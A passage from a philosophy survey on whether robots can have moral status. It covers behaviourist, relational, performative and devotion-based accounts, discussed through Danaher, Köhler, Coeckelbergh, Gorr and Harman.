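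The cases of exclusion favour the realist. Torrance mentions oppressors who falsely deny that their victims can suffer, in order to justify treating them brutally. These oppressors do decide how to treat their victims first, and only then claim to have discovered what they are like. But we can call their denial false only if the victims could suffer all along. The relationist's argument is still a useful warning about evidence. A company that rents out care robots would have a financial motive to find that they feel nothing, and a company that sells companionship might have the opposite motive.

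### Danaher's appeal to behaviour

Another response to the problem of detection accepts that an inner property may be what matters, but treats behaviour as sufficient evidence of it. John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, calls this position ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot is roughly "performatively equivalent" to a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, people should give the robot the same status. Two beings are performatively equivalent if they consistently behave alike in the relevant ways. Danaher concludes that since robots can be equivalent in this sense to people or animals, it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

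Danaher describes his ethical behaviourism as "a normative and epistemic thesis, not a metaphysical one", so he does not claim that moral status consists in behaviour. He follows the behaviourist psychologists, who studied only what they could observe without necessarily denying that anything else existed. Philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle went further and held that statements about mental states are shorthand for statements about behaviour. An ethical behaviourist can agree that dogs have moral status because they are sentient. But people know that dogs are sentient only from the way they yelp and recoil from things that hurt them. If this evidence is good enough for dogs, Danaher argues, then consistency requires people to accept the same evidence from robots or to reconsider what they accept from dogs.

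Danaher applies this reasoning to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that look and act exactly like human beings but have no experiences. He thinks people should treat a zombie like any human being, because they would have no reason to think it was different. He also argues that they could never know for certain that it was a zombie, since no evidence could outweigh the evidence of its behaviour.

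The standard still allows people to detect a fake. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running and jumping, you have grounds to think he was pretending. The care robot could fail in a similar way if it made a distressed sound when someone hit it but otherwise carried on as though nothing had happened, because it wouldn't be behaving like an injured dog. Danaher nevertheless suspects that the threshold for significant moral status is fairly low, and that robots may cross it soon if they haven't already.

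### Blockhead and the Global Brain

Sebastian Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that neither Danaher nor the relationists can avoid difficult questions about minds. He calls a view minimalist if it offers a sufficient condition for granting moral status without taking a position on what has a mind. People must be able to tell whether a thing meets the condition without knowing whether it has a mind, and the condition must have plausible implications for particular cases without relying on a theory of mind. Köhler argues that views which meet the first requirement fail the second.

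Köhler begins with Blockhead, an imaginary creature devised by the philosopher Ned Block. At any moment, a person can tell apart only finitely many inputs and make only finitely many responses, so in principle someone could list every possible input in a human life together with the response to it. Suppose an engineer stores this list on a chip that controls a human-looking body. This "Blockhead twin" behaves just as the human would, but it only looks up its responses. If a boulder were about to crush them both and you could save only one, Köhler thinks it is obvious that you should save the human. He thinks the twin probably has no moral status at all, and that the best explanation is that it has no mind.

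Danaher can reply that the twin isn't equivalent to a human being, because he counts the functional operations of the brain as behaviour and nothing in the twin works like a brain. But Köhler points out that Danaher's verdicts then match those of functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what causes them, what they cause and how they interact with one another. According to functionalists, anything organised like a human mind has a mind.

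Köhler then uses another of Block's examples to test whether this match is a coincidence. In this example, every adult on earth does the job of a single neuron. Each has a phone and instructions about which numbers to call when certain other numbers ring. (There aren't enough people for this, but that doesn't affect the argument.) Together they control a robot body that behaves much like a human being. This "Global Brain" has the same functional organisation as a human brain, so Danaher's broad definition of behaviour doesn't exclude it. Yet Köhler thinks that if you had to choose between killing a human being and shutting down the Global Brain, you should clearly shut down the Global Brain, at least if you share the common intuition that it has no mind.

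Functionalists don't share this intuition. They say that the Global Brain seems mindless only because it is so spread out, and that an intelligent microbe travelling through a human brain might make the same mistake about us. If they persuade you, the choice becomes a real moral dilemma. The system's behaviour and organisation haven't changed, but you now think it has a mind, and your verdict about its moral status has changed too.

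The same thing happens with teleo-functionalism, which says that having mental states depends partly on having the right evolutionary history. If it is true, Data, the android in *Star Trek*, may have no mental states, however human his behaviour. Anyone who accepted the theory would probably not give Data the moral status of a human being. Köhler concludes that ethical behaviourism is plausible only to people who already hold a suitable theory of mind.

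The forced choices show less than Köhler suggests. Many people would save a human rather than a dog from the boulder without hesitation, but they don't conclude that dogs have no moral status. A better test would be whether there is any reason not to smash the Blockhead twin when nothing else is at stake. But this objection doesn't help Danaher, because his principle implies that an equivalent being should have the *same* status as a human.

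Danaher could also object that the examples tell us in advance what is inside the creature, whereas in real life people would have to find out. If they opened up the twin and discovered the chip, that would be one more observation. But they would still need a theory of mind to explain why a chip that looks up responses is evidence against a mind when a network of neurons isn't.

### Robovie in the closet

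Köhler makes the relational view more precise before arguing against it. On one account of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to certain observers in certain conditions. Similarly, he suggests, a relationist could say that a thing has moral status if it makes certain observers in certain conditions feel moral regard for it, which includes sympathy, respect and discomfort at its mistreatment. He allows that this may not be what Coeckelbergh and Gunkel intend. This version closely resembles the schema for the deflationary view, with feelings in place of dispositions to act, and its defenders would also have to decide which observers and conditions to choose.

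His main example is an experiment in which children aged nine to fifteen spent about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. They chatted and played a game, and the robot asked for a hug. An adult then ordered Robovie into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and that it would be lonely. Köhler expects that anyone in the child's position would feel distress on the robot's behalf. But a person in another room was controlling Robovie. Köhler says that once we learn this, we judge that the robot doesn't deserve moral consideration, even if some of the feeling remains.

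It would be implausible to say that Robovie had moral status until the explanation and then lost it, so a relationist needs to say that the earlier response didn't count. Köhler thinks the best way to do this is to appeal to "mindreading", the everyday capacity to tell what others think and feel. Much of our moral regard depends on this capacity, and it can misfire when we meet a machine that imitates a person. The relationist can therefore count only the responses people have when their mindreading is working properly. But to know when it is working properly, we have to know which things have minds, which is the question relationists hoped to avoid.

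Köhler says his argument doesn't assume that only things with minds can have moral status, because people may also have a kind of moral regard that doesn't depend on mindreading, such as what they feel towards a magnificent oak. The argument therefore leaves open whether the sacred mountain has moral status. It applies to robots because the regard they inspire seems to depend on mindreading.

He also considers whether names, relationships and social norms could help the relationist, since Coeckelbergh and Gunkel stress how much these affect people's responses. He answers that these influences can distort responses as well as improve them, so a relationist must already have some way to tell which responses count. Sophia, a humanoid robot, has a name and a public following, but he says people stop being inclined to give it moral status when they learn that it is little more than a chatbot with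 a face. The simplest explanation is that they no longer think it has a mind.

Köhler concludes that judgments about moral status tend to follow judgments about minds, and that any plausible view has to explain why. His evidence is intuitions about a few cases, which he thinks we should trust unless someone gives a good reason not to. Coeckelbergh's work suggests a possible reason for doubt, because he argues that modern culture makes it difficult for people to see robots as anything more than machines. If so, people from another culture might learn how Robovie works and still care about it for its own sake. Showler mentions research suggesting that people in traditional sub-Saharan African societies and contemporary Japan don't rely on the same property-based intuitions. Such differences would limit how widely Köhler's conclusion holds, though they wouldn't show which culture is right about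 Robovie.

### Humans as judge and jury

Gunkel objects to traditional theories partly because they are human-centred. Human beings choose the criteria for moral standing, usually from among their own capacities, and then decide who meets them, acting as both "judge and jury". Barrow argues that the same is true of Gunkel's view. It has no fixed list of criteria, but a human being still responds to the robot, considers the relationship and decides what it is worth. A human being can also decide whether to invite the robot into the home. Sætra (2021) makes a related charge in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*.

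A relationist might answer that any moral theory people use will involve human judgement. That is true, but judgement has a different role in the two views. A dog that a vet judges to be in pain would be in pain without the vet, but if moral status arises from human responses, those responses are part of what gives the dog its status. The relational view is therefore human-centred in a way that the property-based view need not be, even if its defenders have often favoured properties that humans happen to have. Barrow thinks relationists could accept this, but they would then have to give up one of their main complaints about their opponents.

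The problem is clearest for beings that have no relationships with people. Showler discusses Mosakas's example of someone stranded on an island like Robinson Crusoe, with no social ties. The relational view seems to imply that Crusoe has no moral status, while Paro, the robot seal, has some because patients are fond of it. Showler suggests that anyone who had to choose between saving Crusoe and saving Paro would thereby enter a relation with Crusoe. This gives the right answer in that case, but only by requiring very little for a relation. If being able to affect someone is enough, then a person is also related to every machine, stone and stray dog within reach, and something else, most obviously Crusoe's inner properties, has to explain why he matters more than the stone.

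Barrow also objects that relationships give reasons only to the people in them. Soldiers held a funeral for Boomer, a military robot they had grown attached to, but their attachment gave strangers no reason to mourn it. If moral status requires reasons that apply to every moral agent, the relational view seems to be a theory of something other than moral status. Several critics go further and accuse the view of relativism, although Showler thinks they overstate their case.

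### Two approaches for two purposes

Showler proposes keeping both approaches as ways of deliberating rather than as rival theories of what moral status is. He thinks each has a serious weakness. Defenders of the property-based view cannot show that a property gives everyone reasons, whatever they value. Relationists cannot explain why "because she can feel pain" seems such a good answer to a child who asks why he shouldn't pull the cat's tail.

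Showler argues that the property-based approach is useful when people with different values need to agree on what to do. Members of a committee that reviews animal experiments may hold very different moral views, but most will accept that an animal's capacity to suffer is relevant, and they can write rules around it. The approach also helps people clarify what they value. An environmentalist with a vague sense of duty to nature might decide that all living things have value in themselves.

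Relational thinking is more useful when people want to examine or change their values. They can look into how their community came to draw its moral boundaries, how words and names influence them, and what it is like to live with a particular being. Showler thinks art can help too, including films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina*. Such reflection may lead people to notice properties they used to ignore, which committees can then take into account.

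In the nursing home, the manager might use the first approach to write a care-robot policy that staff and residents can all accept. The residents and their families might use the second to think about what the robot has come to mean to them, and whether they want it to have that place in their lives.

This is sensible advice about how to deliberate, but it doesn't settle the dispute about moral status. According to the abstract of Showler's *Putting the Pragmatic Account of Moral Status to Work* (2024), the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon asked for a clearer account of when to use each approach, and observed that Showler seems to conflate what grounds moral status with how to make ethical decisions. The second objection is more serious here. A committee may agree to protect animals that can suffer because its members all happen to care about suffering, but their agreement leaves open whether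 the suffering would matter if they didn't care.

Showler's compromise also requires more concessions from realists than from deflationists. It keeps the realists' talk of properties but adopts the deflationists' claim that reasons depend on what people care about, since Showler holds that whether a property gives someone a reason depends on that person's background values and sense of who they are. Like Williams's theory of reasons, this seems to leave a man who enjoys tormenting a dog with no reason to stop, which most defenders of the property-based view could not accept.

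Philosophers are still looking for a position between the property-based and relational standards. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings in both and take what they call relational continuity as their basis instead. Anyone making such a proposal has to say whether it is a way to make decisions or an account of what makes claims about moral status true. The staff and residents of the nursing home could all agree on a rule against kicking the care robot and still disagree about whether a visitor who broke it would wrong the robot or only the people who are fond of it.

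## Can saying that robots have moral status make it so?

When a wedding officiant says "I now pronounce you husband and wife", she creates a marriage rather than describing one that already exists. In 2023 Coeckelbergh proposed that claims about moral status can work in a similar way. On his view, saying that robots have moral status may help to create that status, even though it sounds like a description.

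### Words that create facts

The proposal relies on speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking. J. L. Austin set it out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He at first contrasted performatives, such as promises and orders, with constatives, such as descriptions, and held that only constatives could be true or false. Searle, in *How Performatives Work*, explains why this contrast failed. Stating that it is raining is as much an action as promising to come, and some performatives, such as warnings, can be true or false.

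Searle classifies speech acts by how the words relate to the world. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, distinguishes five types:

- Assertives, such as "the cat is on the mat", describe how things already are.
- Directives, such as orders and requests, try to get someone else to do something.
- Commissives, such as promises and threats, commit the speaker to doing something.
- Expressives, such as apologies, express a feeling about something the speaker takes for granted.
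- Declarations make something the case by representing it as being the case.

A chairwoman who says "the meeting is adjourned" makes a declaration. Her sentence looks like a report, but it is true only because she said it. The grammar of "robots have moral status" therefore doesn't show whether a speaker is reporting a fact or creating one.

### From banknotes to robots

Searle uses declarations to explain institutions such as money, marriage and government. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but people can buy things with a banknote only because they collectively accept that it has a certain status. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a "status function". People usually assign these functions by a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C".

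A status brings rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. These powers give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they feel like doing. If I have promised to give a talk today, I have a reason to get up even if I would rather stay in bed.

People can accept a status without approving of it. Hindriks (2012), in *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument*, gives the example of Al Gore, who said he accepted the court decision that ended his hopes of the presidency in 2000, though he strongly disagreed with it.

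Hindriks also separates the rule about which things have a status from the rule about what the status involves. The table shows how both rules apply to a banknote and to the care robot.

| | Banknote | Care robot |
|---|---|---|
| X (the thing) | A one-dollar bill that the Federal Reserve issued | A robot that looks after residents |
| Y (the status) | Legal tender | Moral patient |
| C (the context) | The United States | The nursing home |
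| What Y involves | Creditors must accept it in payment of a debt | People must treat it well for its own sake |

If people in the United States accept the rule about dollar bills, and the paper in your pocket is one, then your creditor has to take it. There is nothing more to find out about the paper. The robot column works the same way only if acceptance can create moral status. Acceptance can't create everything. As Hindriks remarks, a group doesn't make reindeer fly by collectively accepting that they can. Defenders of the property-based view think moral status is like flight in this respect, while defenders of the performative view think it is like money. We can't tell from the formula who is right.

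It is also unclear whether acceptance creates the right kind of duty. Hindriks draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argues that collective acceptance can create obligations that don't depend on any moral principle. But she regards these obligations as social, not moral. They take priority over a person's preferences, though moral reasons can override them. For example, a committee member who publicly disagrees with the committee's agreed position has to make clear that she is speaking for herself. Similarly, if everyone in the nursing home accepts a rule against kicking the robot, the night porter may have a duty to follow it even if he finds it silly. But he could owe that duty only to the other people in the home, in which case the robot would have no moral status.

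### Weak and strong versions of the performative view

Coeckelbergh's main example is human rights. He argues that written declarations and the ceremonies around them established human rights as a social fact, which people can now appeal to when a government mistreats someone. Likewise, a person who says that refugees have human rights is both describing refugees and demanding that others protect them. Coeckelbergh also draws on the theorist Judith Butler, who argued that people create gender through repeated acts. He thinks people have to keep confirming human rights through what they say and do, or the original declarations mean little.

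He distinguishes a weak version of the performative view from a strong one. On the weak version, speech plays a large part in how people come to treat something as a moral patient, but it remains open whether the thing really is one. On the strong version, moral status consists entirely of social facts that people create through speech and other acts. This is a form of the deflationary view, and it makes moral status relative to a society, although Coeckelbergh denies that it leaves the matter to individual opinion.

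Suppose the nursing home staff call the robot "she" and ask visitors not to upset her. According to the weak version, this way of talking affects how visitors behave. According to the strong version, if the practice is well enough established, the robot has moral status in that community, and nobody needs to know whether it can feel anything.

A moral realist can accept the weak version, which may matter a great deal in practice. *The second half of harness design* (2026) applies Searle's theory to AI agents. It denies that social recognition necessarily gives them moral status but suggests that, by working with them and assigning them roles, people may already be deciding how to treat them before anyone knows whether they have experiences.

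Coeckelbergh doubts that one can hold the weak version without ending up with the strong one. Someone who insists that all humans have rights, whatever anybody says, is also trying to get others to respect those rights, so her claim is a performance too. And if people know about moral status only through language, Coeckelbergh sees no clear way to limit the effects of performance to the social world and not extend them to morality.

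Coeckelbergh's argument shows that people do things by making claims about moral status, but not that one of those things is creating moral status. Every statement is an action, as Searle points out, but nobody makes it rain by stating that it is raining. Needing language to know about moral status doesn't show that language creates it either, just as inventing the concept of an electron didn't create electrons.

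### Who could declare it?

The philosopher Miriam Gorr replied to Coeckelbergh in 2024. She takes the performative view to be that people who say a thing has moral status are making a declaration, and that a successful declaration creates the institutional fact that the thing has moral status. Coeckelbergh doesn't explain how words could have this power, so Gorr looks for an explanation in Searle's theory. A declaration might succeed because of existing conventions, or people might accept it without them. She argues that neither possibility gives a plausible account of moral status.

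Where conventions already exist, Searle gives four conditions for a successful declaration:

1. There is an institution that goes beyond language, such as marriage.
2. The speaker, and sometimes the hearer, has a special position in that institution.
3. By convention, uttering certain sentences counts as making the declaration.
4. The speaker intends the utterance to create the fact.

A wedding normally meets all four conditions. A guest can't marry the couple by saying the officiant's words, because the guest lacks the special position. Nobody gets married when the officiant says them at a rehearsal, because she doesn't yet intend to marry the couple.

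Gorr leaves open whether morality is an institution, but she argues that moral talk fails the second and third conditions. If her neighbour tells her that toasters have moral status, she acquires no duties to toasters, because he has no authority to impose moral duties on other people. If everyone had this authority, no fact could result, because people disagree about almost every moral question and their declarations would conflict.

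There is also no convention that saying "robots have moral status" makes it so. In moral discussion, people expect a speaker to justify such a claim and dismiss it as dogma if she can't. There is a particular reason to want justification when the claim is about machines. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) notes that developers design social AI to evoke moral responses, which increases the risk that people will respond mistakenly. It concludes that we need further grounds for deciding which relationships really call for ascribing moral status.

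Some people do have more limited authority. The manager of the nursing home can give her staff a duty not to kick the robot by announcing that nobody may kick it. But she could make the same rule about the vending machine, and neither rule would make the machine matter for its own sake. Gorr accepts that law and some religious traditions have real authority figures, but she thinks everyday morality has none.

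### Acceptance without a declaration

Perhaps "robots have moral status" is a proposal that anyone may put to society and that takes effect if others accept it. People inventing a game can make rules this way before they have any rules about who may make them. Gorr thinks this account may be closest to what Coeckelbergh has in mind, since Coeckelbergh says that users, developers and policymakers all help to create the status of robots.

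But collective acceptance can develop without any declaration. In *Whatever You Say*, a review of Searle's *Making the Social World* in The New Republic, the philosopher Simon Blackburn recalls David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. They row together without a promise or contract, because each benefits from rowing only if the other rows too. Blackburn says that conventions can be "slow growths" that arise as people recognise such mutual advantages. Gorr adds that people's emotional reactions and sense of fairness can support a convention. As she points out, Coeckelbergh himself wrote earlier that nobody can simply declare who belongs to the moral community, because membership has to grow.

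Searle agrees that nobody needs to utter a declaration, but he replies that people must still represent the status in a way that has the same logical form. If a group of friends won't decide anything until Sally arrives, they are treating her as their boss, even though nobody appointed her. Gorr finds this reply too vague to help. If it means only that people use language to think about institutions, it is true but not very interesting.

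In *Making the Social World*, another review of the book, Tsohatzidis identifies a deeper problem. Searle defines a declaration as an utterance that creates a fact simply by presenting it as already true. But he also says that institutional facts can't exist unless a community accepts them. If a speaker's words have no effect until the community accepts them, the words alone haven't created a fact, so by Searle's definition the speaker hasn't made a declaration.

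These objections undermine the comparison with weddings, but they don't refute the strong version of the performative view. Coeckelbergh counts speech, gestures and other conduct as performances. He could therefore say that the care robot gained moral status gradually, without any declaration, as residents greeted it, apologised to it and protected it. Gorr's argument about slow growth is compatible with this, because it shows that collective acceptance can arise without declarations but leaves open whether moral status is anything more than collective acceptance.

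### The case of *Animal Liberation*

Coeckelbergh also discusses Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), in which Singer argues, as a realist would, that animals have moral status because they can suffer. Coeckelbergh says that Singer's words also changed the way many readers thought about their food and improved the situation of some animals. He concludes that the words were politically performative, even though Singer presented them as a description.

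Gorr answers that *Animal Liberation* doesn't meet the conditions for a declaration. The book made Singer famous, but it gave him no authority to settle moral questions. R. G. Frey, a philosopher of the same period, argued that animals have no moral status, and he had as much authority to declare that as Singer had to declare the opposite. If Singer only meant to convince readers of something he believed, he also lacked the intention that Searle's fourth condition requires, and people don't make declarations by accident. Finally, the book influenced people through its argument, and Singer would have changed far fewer minds by just announcing that animals have moral status.

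If the book was instead a proposal, Gorr doubts that society has accepted it. Some countries have passed better laws, but meat consumption is rising, and most farmed animals are still kept in cruel conditions. People agree much more firmly about which pieces of paper are money. Where attitudes have changed, persuasion is enough to explain the change. Singer's argument changed the behaviour only of people who found something convincing in it, or in what others made of it, unlike a judge's sentence, which takes effect whether or not the prisoner finds it convincing.

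The strong version also has the odd implication that the conclusion of Singer's book was false when he published it, because animals would have moral status only once a society accepted that they do. The first readers he convinced would have been mistaken, and their belief could become true only if enough other people made the same mistake. Coeckelbergh could avoid this by reading the conclusion as a proposal, but then it would be hard to see why Singer offered the suffering of animals as evidence for it.

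### Rights that nobody recognises

A similar problem arises for human rights. *A Critique of the Status Function Account of Human Rights* describes two common intuitions about the right to free speech. One is that the right exists because institutions say so, and the other is that institutions merely recognise a right people already have. Searle thinks human rights are status functions, but he wants to allow for both intuitions. He compares human rights with citizenship. If officials deny someone born in the United States the rights of citizenship, we can say that he still has those rights but the officials don't recognise them.

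Åsa Burman argues that the comparison works only for individuals. The man who was denied his rights can still be a citizen because there is already a general rule about who counts as one. If nobody had ever accepted such a rule, Searle's theory implies that he would have no citizenship. By the same reasoning, people had no human rights before anyone thought of them. The strong version of the performative view also implies this, so the first people to claim human rights for everyone would have been claiming rights that nobody yet had.

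Searle doesn't think that declaring human rights is enough to justify them. He says a justification requires a theory of human nature and an account of what is valuable. For example, he defends free speech on the grounds that speaking is essential to human life and that speaking freely is valuable. If people need reasons of this kind before they declare a right, a critic can ask why those reasons don't already establish a moral claim.

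### Don and Susan

Gorr's other objection is that the performative view can account for too little moral argument. She imagines Don and Susan, who come from different communities. In Don's community, people treat robots kindly and frown on anyone who doesn't. In Susan's, people regard robots as mere machines and give them no special consideration. According to the performative view, it is an institutional fact in Don's community that robots have moral status, and an institutional fact in Susan's that they do not.

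When Don and Susan meet, we would expect them to be able to argue about this. Don could explain the beliefs, feelings or religious convictions behind his community's practice, and they might discover a principle they both accept. But if ascriptions of moral status are declarations, Gorr thinks, Don can say only that his community has declared robots to have moral status, which gives Susan no reason to treat robots differently. They would be like parents who announce different names for their baby. Such parents are finding out who has the authority to choose the name, and neither is mistaken about what it is.

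This objection is hasty, because there can be good reasons for making a declaration even if it would take effect without them. Parents who disagree about a name can argue about which one would be better. A parliament can set a speed limit without justifying it, but its members can debate what the limit should be. Don could therefore try to persuade Susan that her community should declare that robots have moral status.

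It is hard to say what his reasons would be. Suppose he tells Susan that kicking a robot hurts it. If this gives her a reason, for the robots' own sake, not to kick them, the robots already have moral status, and a declaration isn't needed to create it. Suppose instead he says that people who are kind to robots tend to be kinder to one another. That may be a good reason to adopt his community's practice, but it supports only an indirect duty, like Kant's duty not to be cruel to animals.

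A deflationist can reply that pain gives Susan a reason only if she or her community cares about it. But then moral status depends on what people care about, whether or not they declare anything, so the performative view adds little to the dispositional account.

### Claims about moral status as assertions

Gorr recommends treating claims about moral status as assertions. People who assert something commit themselves to its truth and usually want to convince others of it. This fits moral discussion better. Anyone can make an assertion without holding a special position, and listeners can reasonably ask for evidence or argument. And if Don asserts that robots have moral status and Susan denies it, they contradict each other, at least if neither is talking only about the rules of their own community.

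Her proposal concerns what speakers are doing, so it doesn't show that any of their claims are true. Error theorists agree that moral claims are assertions, but think that none of them are true. The proposal is also compatible with the view that moral status is a social construct. A cashier who says "this is a twenty-dollar bill" is asserting an institutional fact. Similarly, a resident who says that the care robot matters could be asserting a fact that consists in her community's acceptance, and her saying so wouldn't make it a fact.

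None of this refutes the weak version of the performative view, because assertions can change how people treat things. A defender might also argue that a single utterance can be both an assertion and a declaration. *A Realer Institutional Reality* (Flynn, 2012) develops an example from Searle about a baseball umpire. When the umpire calls a pitch a strike, it counts as a strike in the game. But he is supposed to call a strike only when the pitch meets the definition in the rules, so his call can be wrong.

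Flynn thinks many institutions depend on beliefs that work in both ways. In the Declaration of Independence, the American founders listed truths they considered self-evident and used them to justify declaring the colonies independent. They believed these truths held regardless of anything people had set up. A parliament that recognised care robots as moral patients might do something similar. It would create legal protections for robots and also assert that robots deserve them.

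This combination fits the weak version more easily than the strong one. If parliament can be wrong about what robots deserve, moral status seems to depend on more than parliament's decision. Defenders of the strong version could reply that people also wrote the baseball rules that define a strike, yet an umpire can misapply them. Perhaps a society can misapply its own moral principles in the same way. If Don's and Susan's communities both accept that anything capable of suffering matters for its own sake, one of them may be wrong about robots by a standard they share. But if Susan's community doesn't accept that principle, the strong version gives Don no grounds for saying it should.

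## Can loving or worshipping an object give it moral status?

On the strong performative view, moral status depends on what a whole community accepts. But perhaps a thing can have moral status even if only some people love or worship it. Their devotion would then give reasons even to people who don't share it. In *Sacred mountains and beloved fetuses*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2007) argues that devotion cannot give a thing moral status, and she offers a different explanation of why people should be careful with what others hold dear.

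### The hikers and the mountain

Harman imagines a tribe that worships a mountain. Its members believe the mountain matters in its own right and protects them, and that any human presence on it harms it and is a great tragedy. There are other mountains nearby that are suitable for hiking and that nobody worships, but this one offers a slightly more enjoyable walk. A group of hikers who know all this decide to climb it anyway, and the tribe will never find out.

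Harman thinks the tribe's worship clearly gives the hikers some reason not to go. The tribe will never hear of the hike, so the reason can't be that it would upset them. A natural explanation is that their worship has given the mountain moral status, which the hikers are callously ignoring. Similarly, people who don't share the Jewish faith may kiss a Jewish holy book after dropping it, because believers show the book that respect.

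Harman calls the general principle "Attributions Endow". Under this principle, if some people worship a thing or care deeply about its well-being, that is enough to give it moral status.

Mary Anne Warren made a related suggestion in 1997. She allowed that people might be able to protect sacred places without owing anything to the places themselves. But she thought it difficult to respect people without also respecting, to some degree, the things to which they accord strong moral status, and she called respect "transitive" in this sense. As Harman points out, this is weaker than Attributions Endow, because Warren seems to be talking about only some cases, and she says that we should accord these things moral status, not that they have it. Harman suspects that Warren means they do have it, since otherwise she would be asking people to deceive themselves.

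### Strangers who love a fetus

In Harman's counterexample, a woman called Nina becomes pregnant despite using two forms of contraception and decides to have an abortion. Protesters outside the clinic guess correctly why she has come and shout that they love her baby even if she doesn't. They sincerely love this particular fetus, will mourn it, and will ask others to pray for it. Attributions Endow therefore implies that Nina's fetus has moral status because these strangers love it, and Harman expects many people to find that intolerable.

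A defender could reply that the fetus has moral status anyway, and that love makes a difference only to things that would otherwise have none. Harman therefore revises the principle so that it covers only things that otherwise lack moral status. Her argument against the revised principle is short:

1. Fetuses that have not yet become conscious lack moral status.
2. If love or worship gives moral status to things that otherwise lack it, then many of these fetuses have moral status, because protesters love them.
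3. So love or worship does not always give moral status to things that otherwise lack it.

The defender might say that the fetus gains only a little moral status. Harman finds this hard to maintain. The protesters feel as strongly as anyone can about something that isn't conscious, and they think the fetus matters as much as any person. Abortion also deprives the fetus of a whole life, which would be a very great harm to anything that mattered at all. The defender would therefore have to say that even great harms matter little when they happen to beings of low status, but Harman denies that moral status has degrees of this kind.

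### Looking for a principled line

Defenders can instead claim that love or worship only *sometimes* gives a thing moral status, giving it to the mountain but not to Nina's fetus. Harman replies that the two cases don't differ in any relevant way. The protesters' feelings are as intense as the tribe's, and some protesters have made their protests the central project of their lives.

An obvious difference between the cases is how much the status would burden other people. The hikers would miss out on a slightly nicer walk, while Nina would face a moral reason against a decision about her own body and about becoming a parent. Harman agrees that this difference affects what people should do, but thinks it is the wrong type of fact to settle whether something has moral status. Nina's interests might outweigh a claim that the fetus has, but it is hard to see how they could determine whether the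 fetus has a claim.

This reply is less effective against someone who holds the deflationary view. If people construct moral status, they can take the burdens on others into account, as a parliament does when it decides which buildings to protect. But then the deflationist can no longer use the mountain's status to explain the hikers' reason, because saying that the mountain has moral status would only state the result of weighing the tribe's devotion against the hikers' enjoyment.

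The deflationist could also say that the mountain matters for the tribe but not for the hikers, as the dispositional schema allows. This avoids the problem about Nina, because the fetus would matter for the protesters but not for her. But then the hikers have no reason to stay away, and the principle was attractive because it gave them one.

In *It's Complicated*, K. Lindsey Chambers argues that an early fetus can come to have moral claims on people who have decided to create a person, either by trying to conceive or by choosing to continue a pregnancy. This would explain why prospective parents owe something to a fetus they want, while a stranger's love creates no claim on Nina. But it wouldn't give the hikers obligations to the mountain, because they haven't made the commitments that might bind the tribe. Claims that hold only against people who have taken on a project also fall short of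 moral status as defined earlier, which gives reasons to every moral agent.

In *Loving Someone Whose Death Wouldn't Matter*, Harman (2024) explains the difference between fetuses without appealing to anyone's commitments. On her "Ever Conscious View", a living thing has moral status if and only if it is conscious at some time. A fetus that will become a child therefore already has moral status, while one that dies before becoming conscious never had it. She still rejects the claim that loving something gives it moral status. She cites the stranger who says "I love your fetus", and she argues that moral status should be intrinsic, meaning that it depends on the thing itself. In 2007 she declined to assume this because it would have settled the question in advance, and a deflationist can object to it now for the same reason.

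### How much depends on the premise about fetuses

Harman acknowledges that the first premise of her argument is very controversial. Many people believe that every fetus has moral status from the start. On their view, Nina's fetus has moral status whether or not anyone loves it, so the example can't show that love fails to confer moral status.

Harman still draws a weaker conclusion, that the principle is more controversial than it first appeared, even though it seemed almost uncontroversial that worship gives the mountain moral status. If worship and love always give their objects moral status, then Nina's fetus has it too, which is deeply controversial. If they do so only sometimes, someone has to explain why, and Harman finds no good explanation.

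She also observes that opponents of abortion don't argue that fetuses matter because protesters love them. They appeal to a fetus's humanity or potential, and most would say it would matter just as much if nobody cared about it. The two sides of the abortion debate therefore largely agree that if a fetus has moral status, love is not the source.

An example without a fetus would avoid the controversial premise. Suppose a stranger comes to adore a man's old car, believes it matters for its own sake, and begs him not to scrap it. Few people would conclude that the car now has moral status. But a defender could say that one person's infatuation is very different from a people's religion. Harman's example is harder to dismiss this way because the protesters are numerous, devout and organised, as the tribe may be.

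If love can raise moral status, consistency might seem to require that contempt can lower it, so that a racist's attitudes would lower the status of his victims, which is absurd. Harman does not rely on this argument, because a defender can say that being loved is one of several ways to gain moral status, and that contempt takes nothing away from a being that has it on other grounds. Someone who thinks that love adds to the effect of properties like sentience can give this answer, but a deflationist who thinks that moral status depends only on attitudes cannot, since a being that everyone despised would have no other grounds for it.

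### Harm that nobody discovers

Harman argues that the hikers should stay off the mountain because the hike is bad for the members of the tribe, even though they never learn of it. She compares them to a woman whose husband has a long affair that she never discovers and that doesn't affect her experience. Her life still seems to go worse, because she wanted him to be faithful and he wasn't. On this account, the hikers' reason to stay away comes from the moral status of the tribe members and doesn't depend on the mountain having any.

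DeGrazia and Millum also trace any duty to the mountain to the believers' interests. In *Moral Status*, they doubt that sacred objects matter in themselves, since what people hold sacred varies so much between cultures. That variation is weak evidence on its own, because cultures also disagree about which animals matter.

The protesters want something just as badly as the tribe does, so Harman has to explain why the abortion isn't bad for them too. Not every frustrated desire makes a person's life worse. She imagines Sally, who is fascinated by a young man in her local video shop, never speaks to him, and hopes he will always be alone. If he finds a girlfriend and Sally never hears about it, nothing bad has happened to Sally. But some distant events do affect how well a life goes. Ellen spends years raising money for famine relief, and the famine ends after her death. Harman thinks Ellen's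 life goes better because her project succeeded.

Projects can thus extend what counts as part of a person's life, but other people sometimes have a veto. Harman's final account applies when someone's project concerns a *central* part of the life of another person with whom they are otherwise unconnected:

- If the other person should not reject the project, its success or failure affects the well-being of the person whose project it is.
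- If the other person should reject it, its success or failure has no such effect.
- In all other cases, it has an effect only if the other person doesn't reject the project and wouldn't reject it if they formed an attitude towards it.

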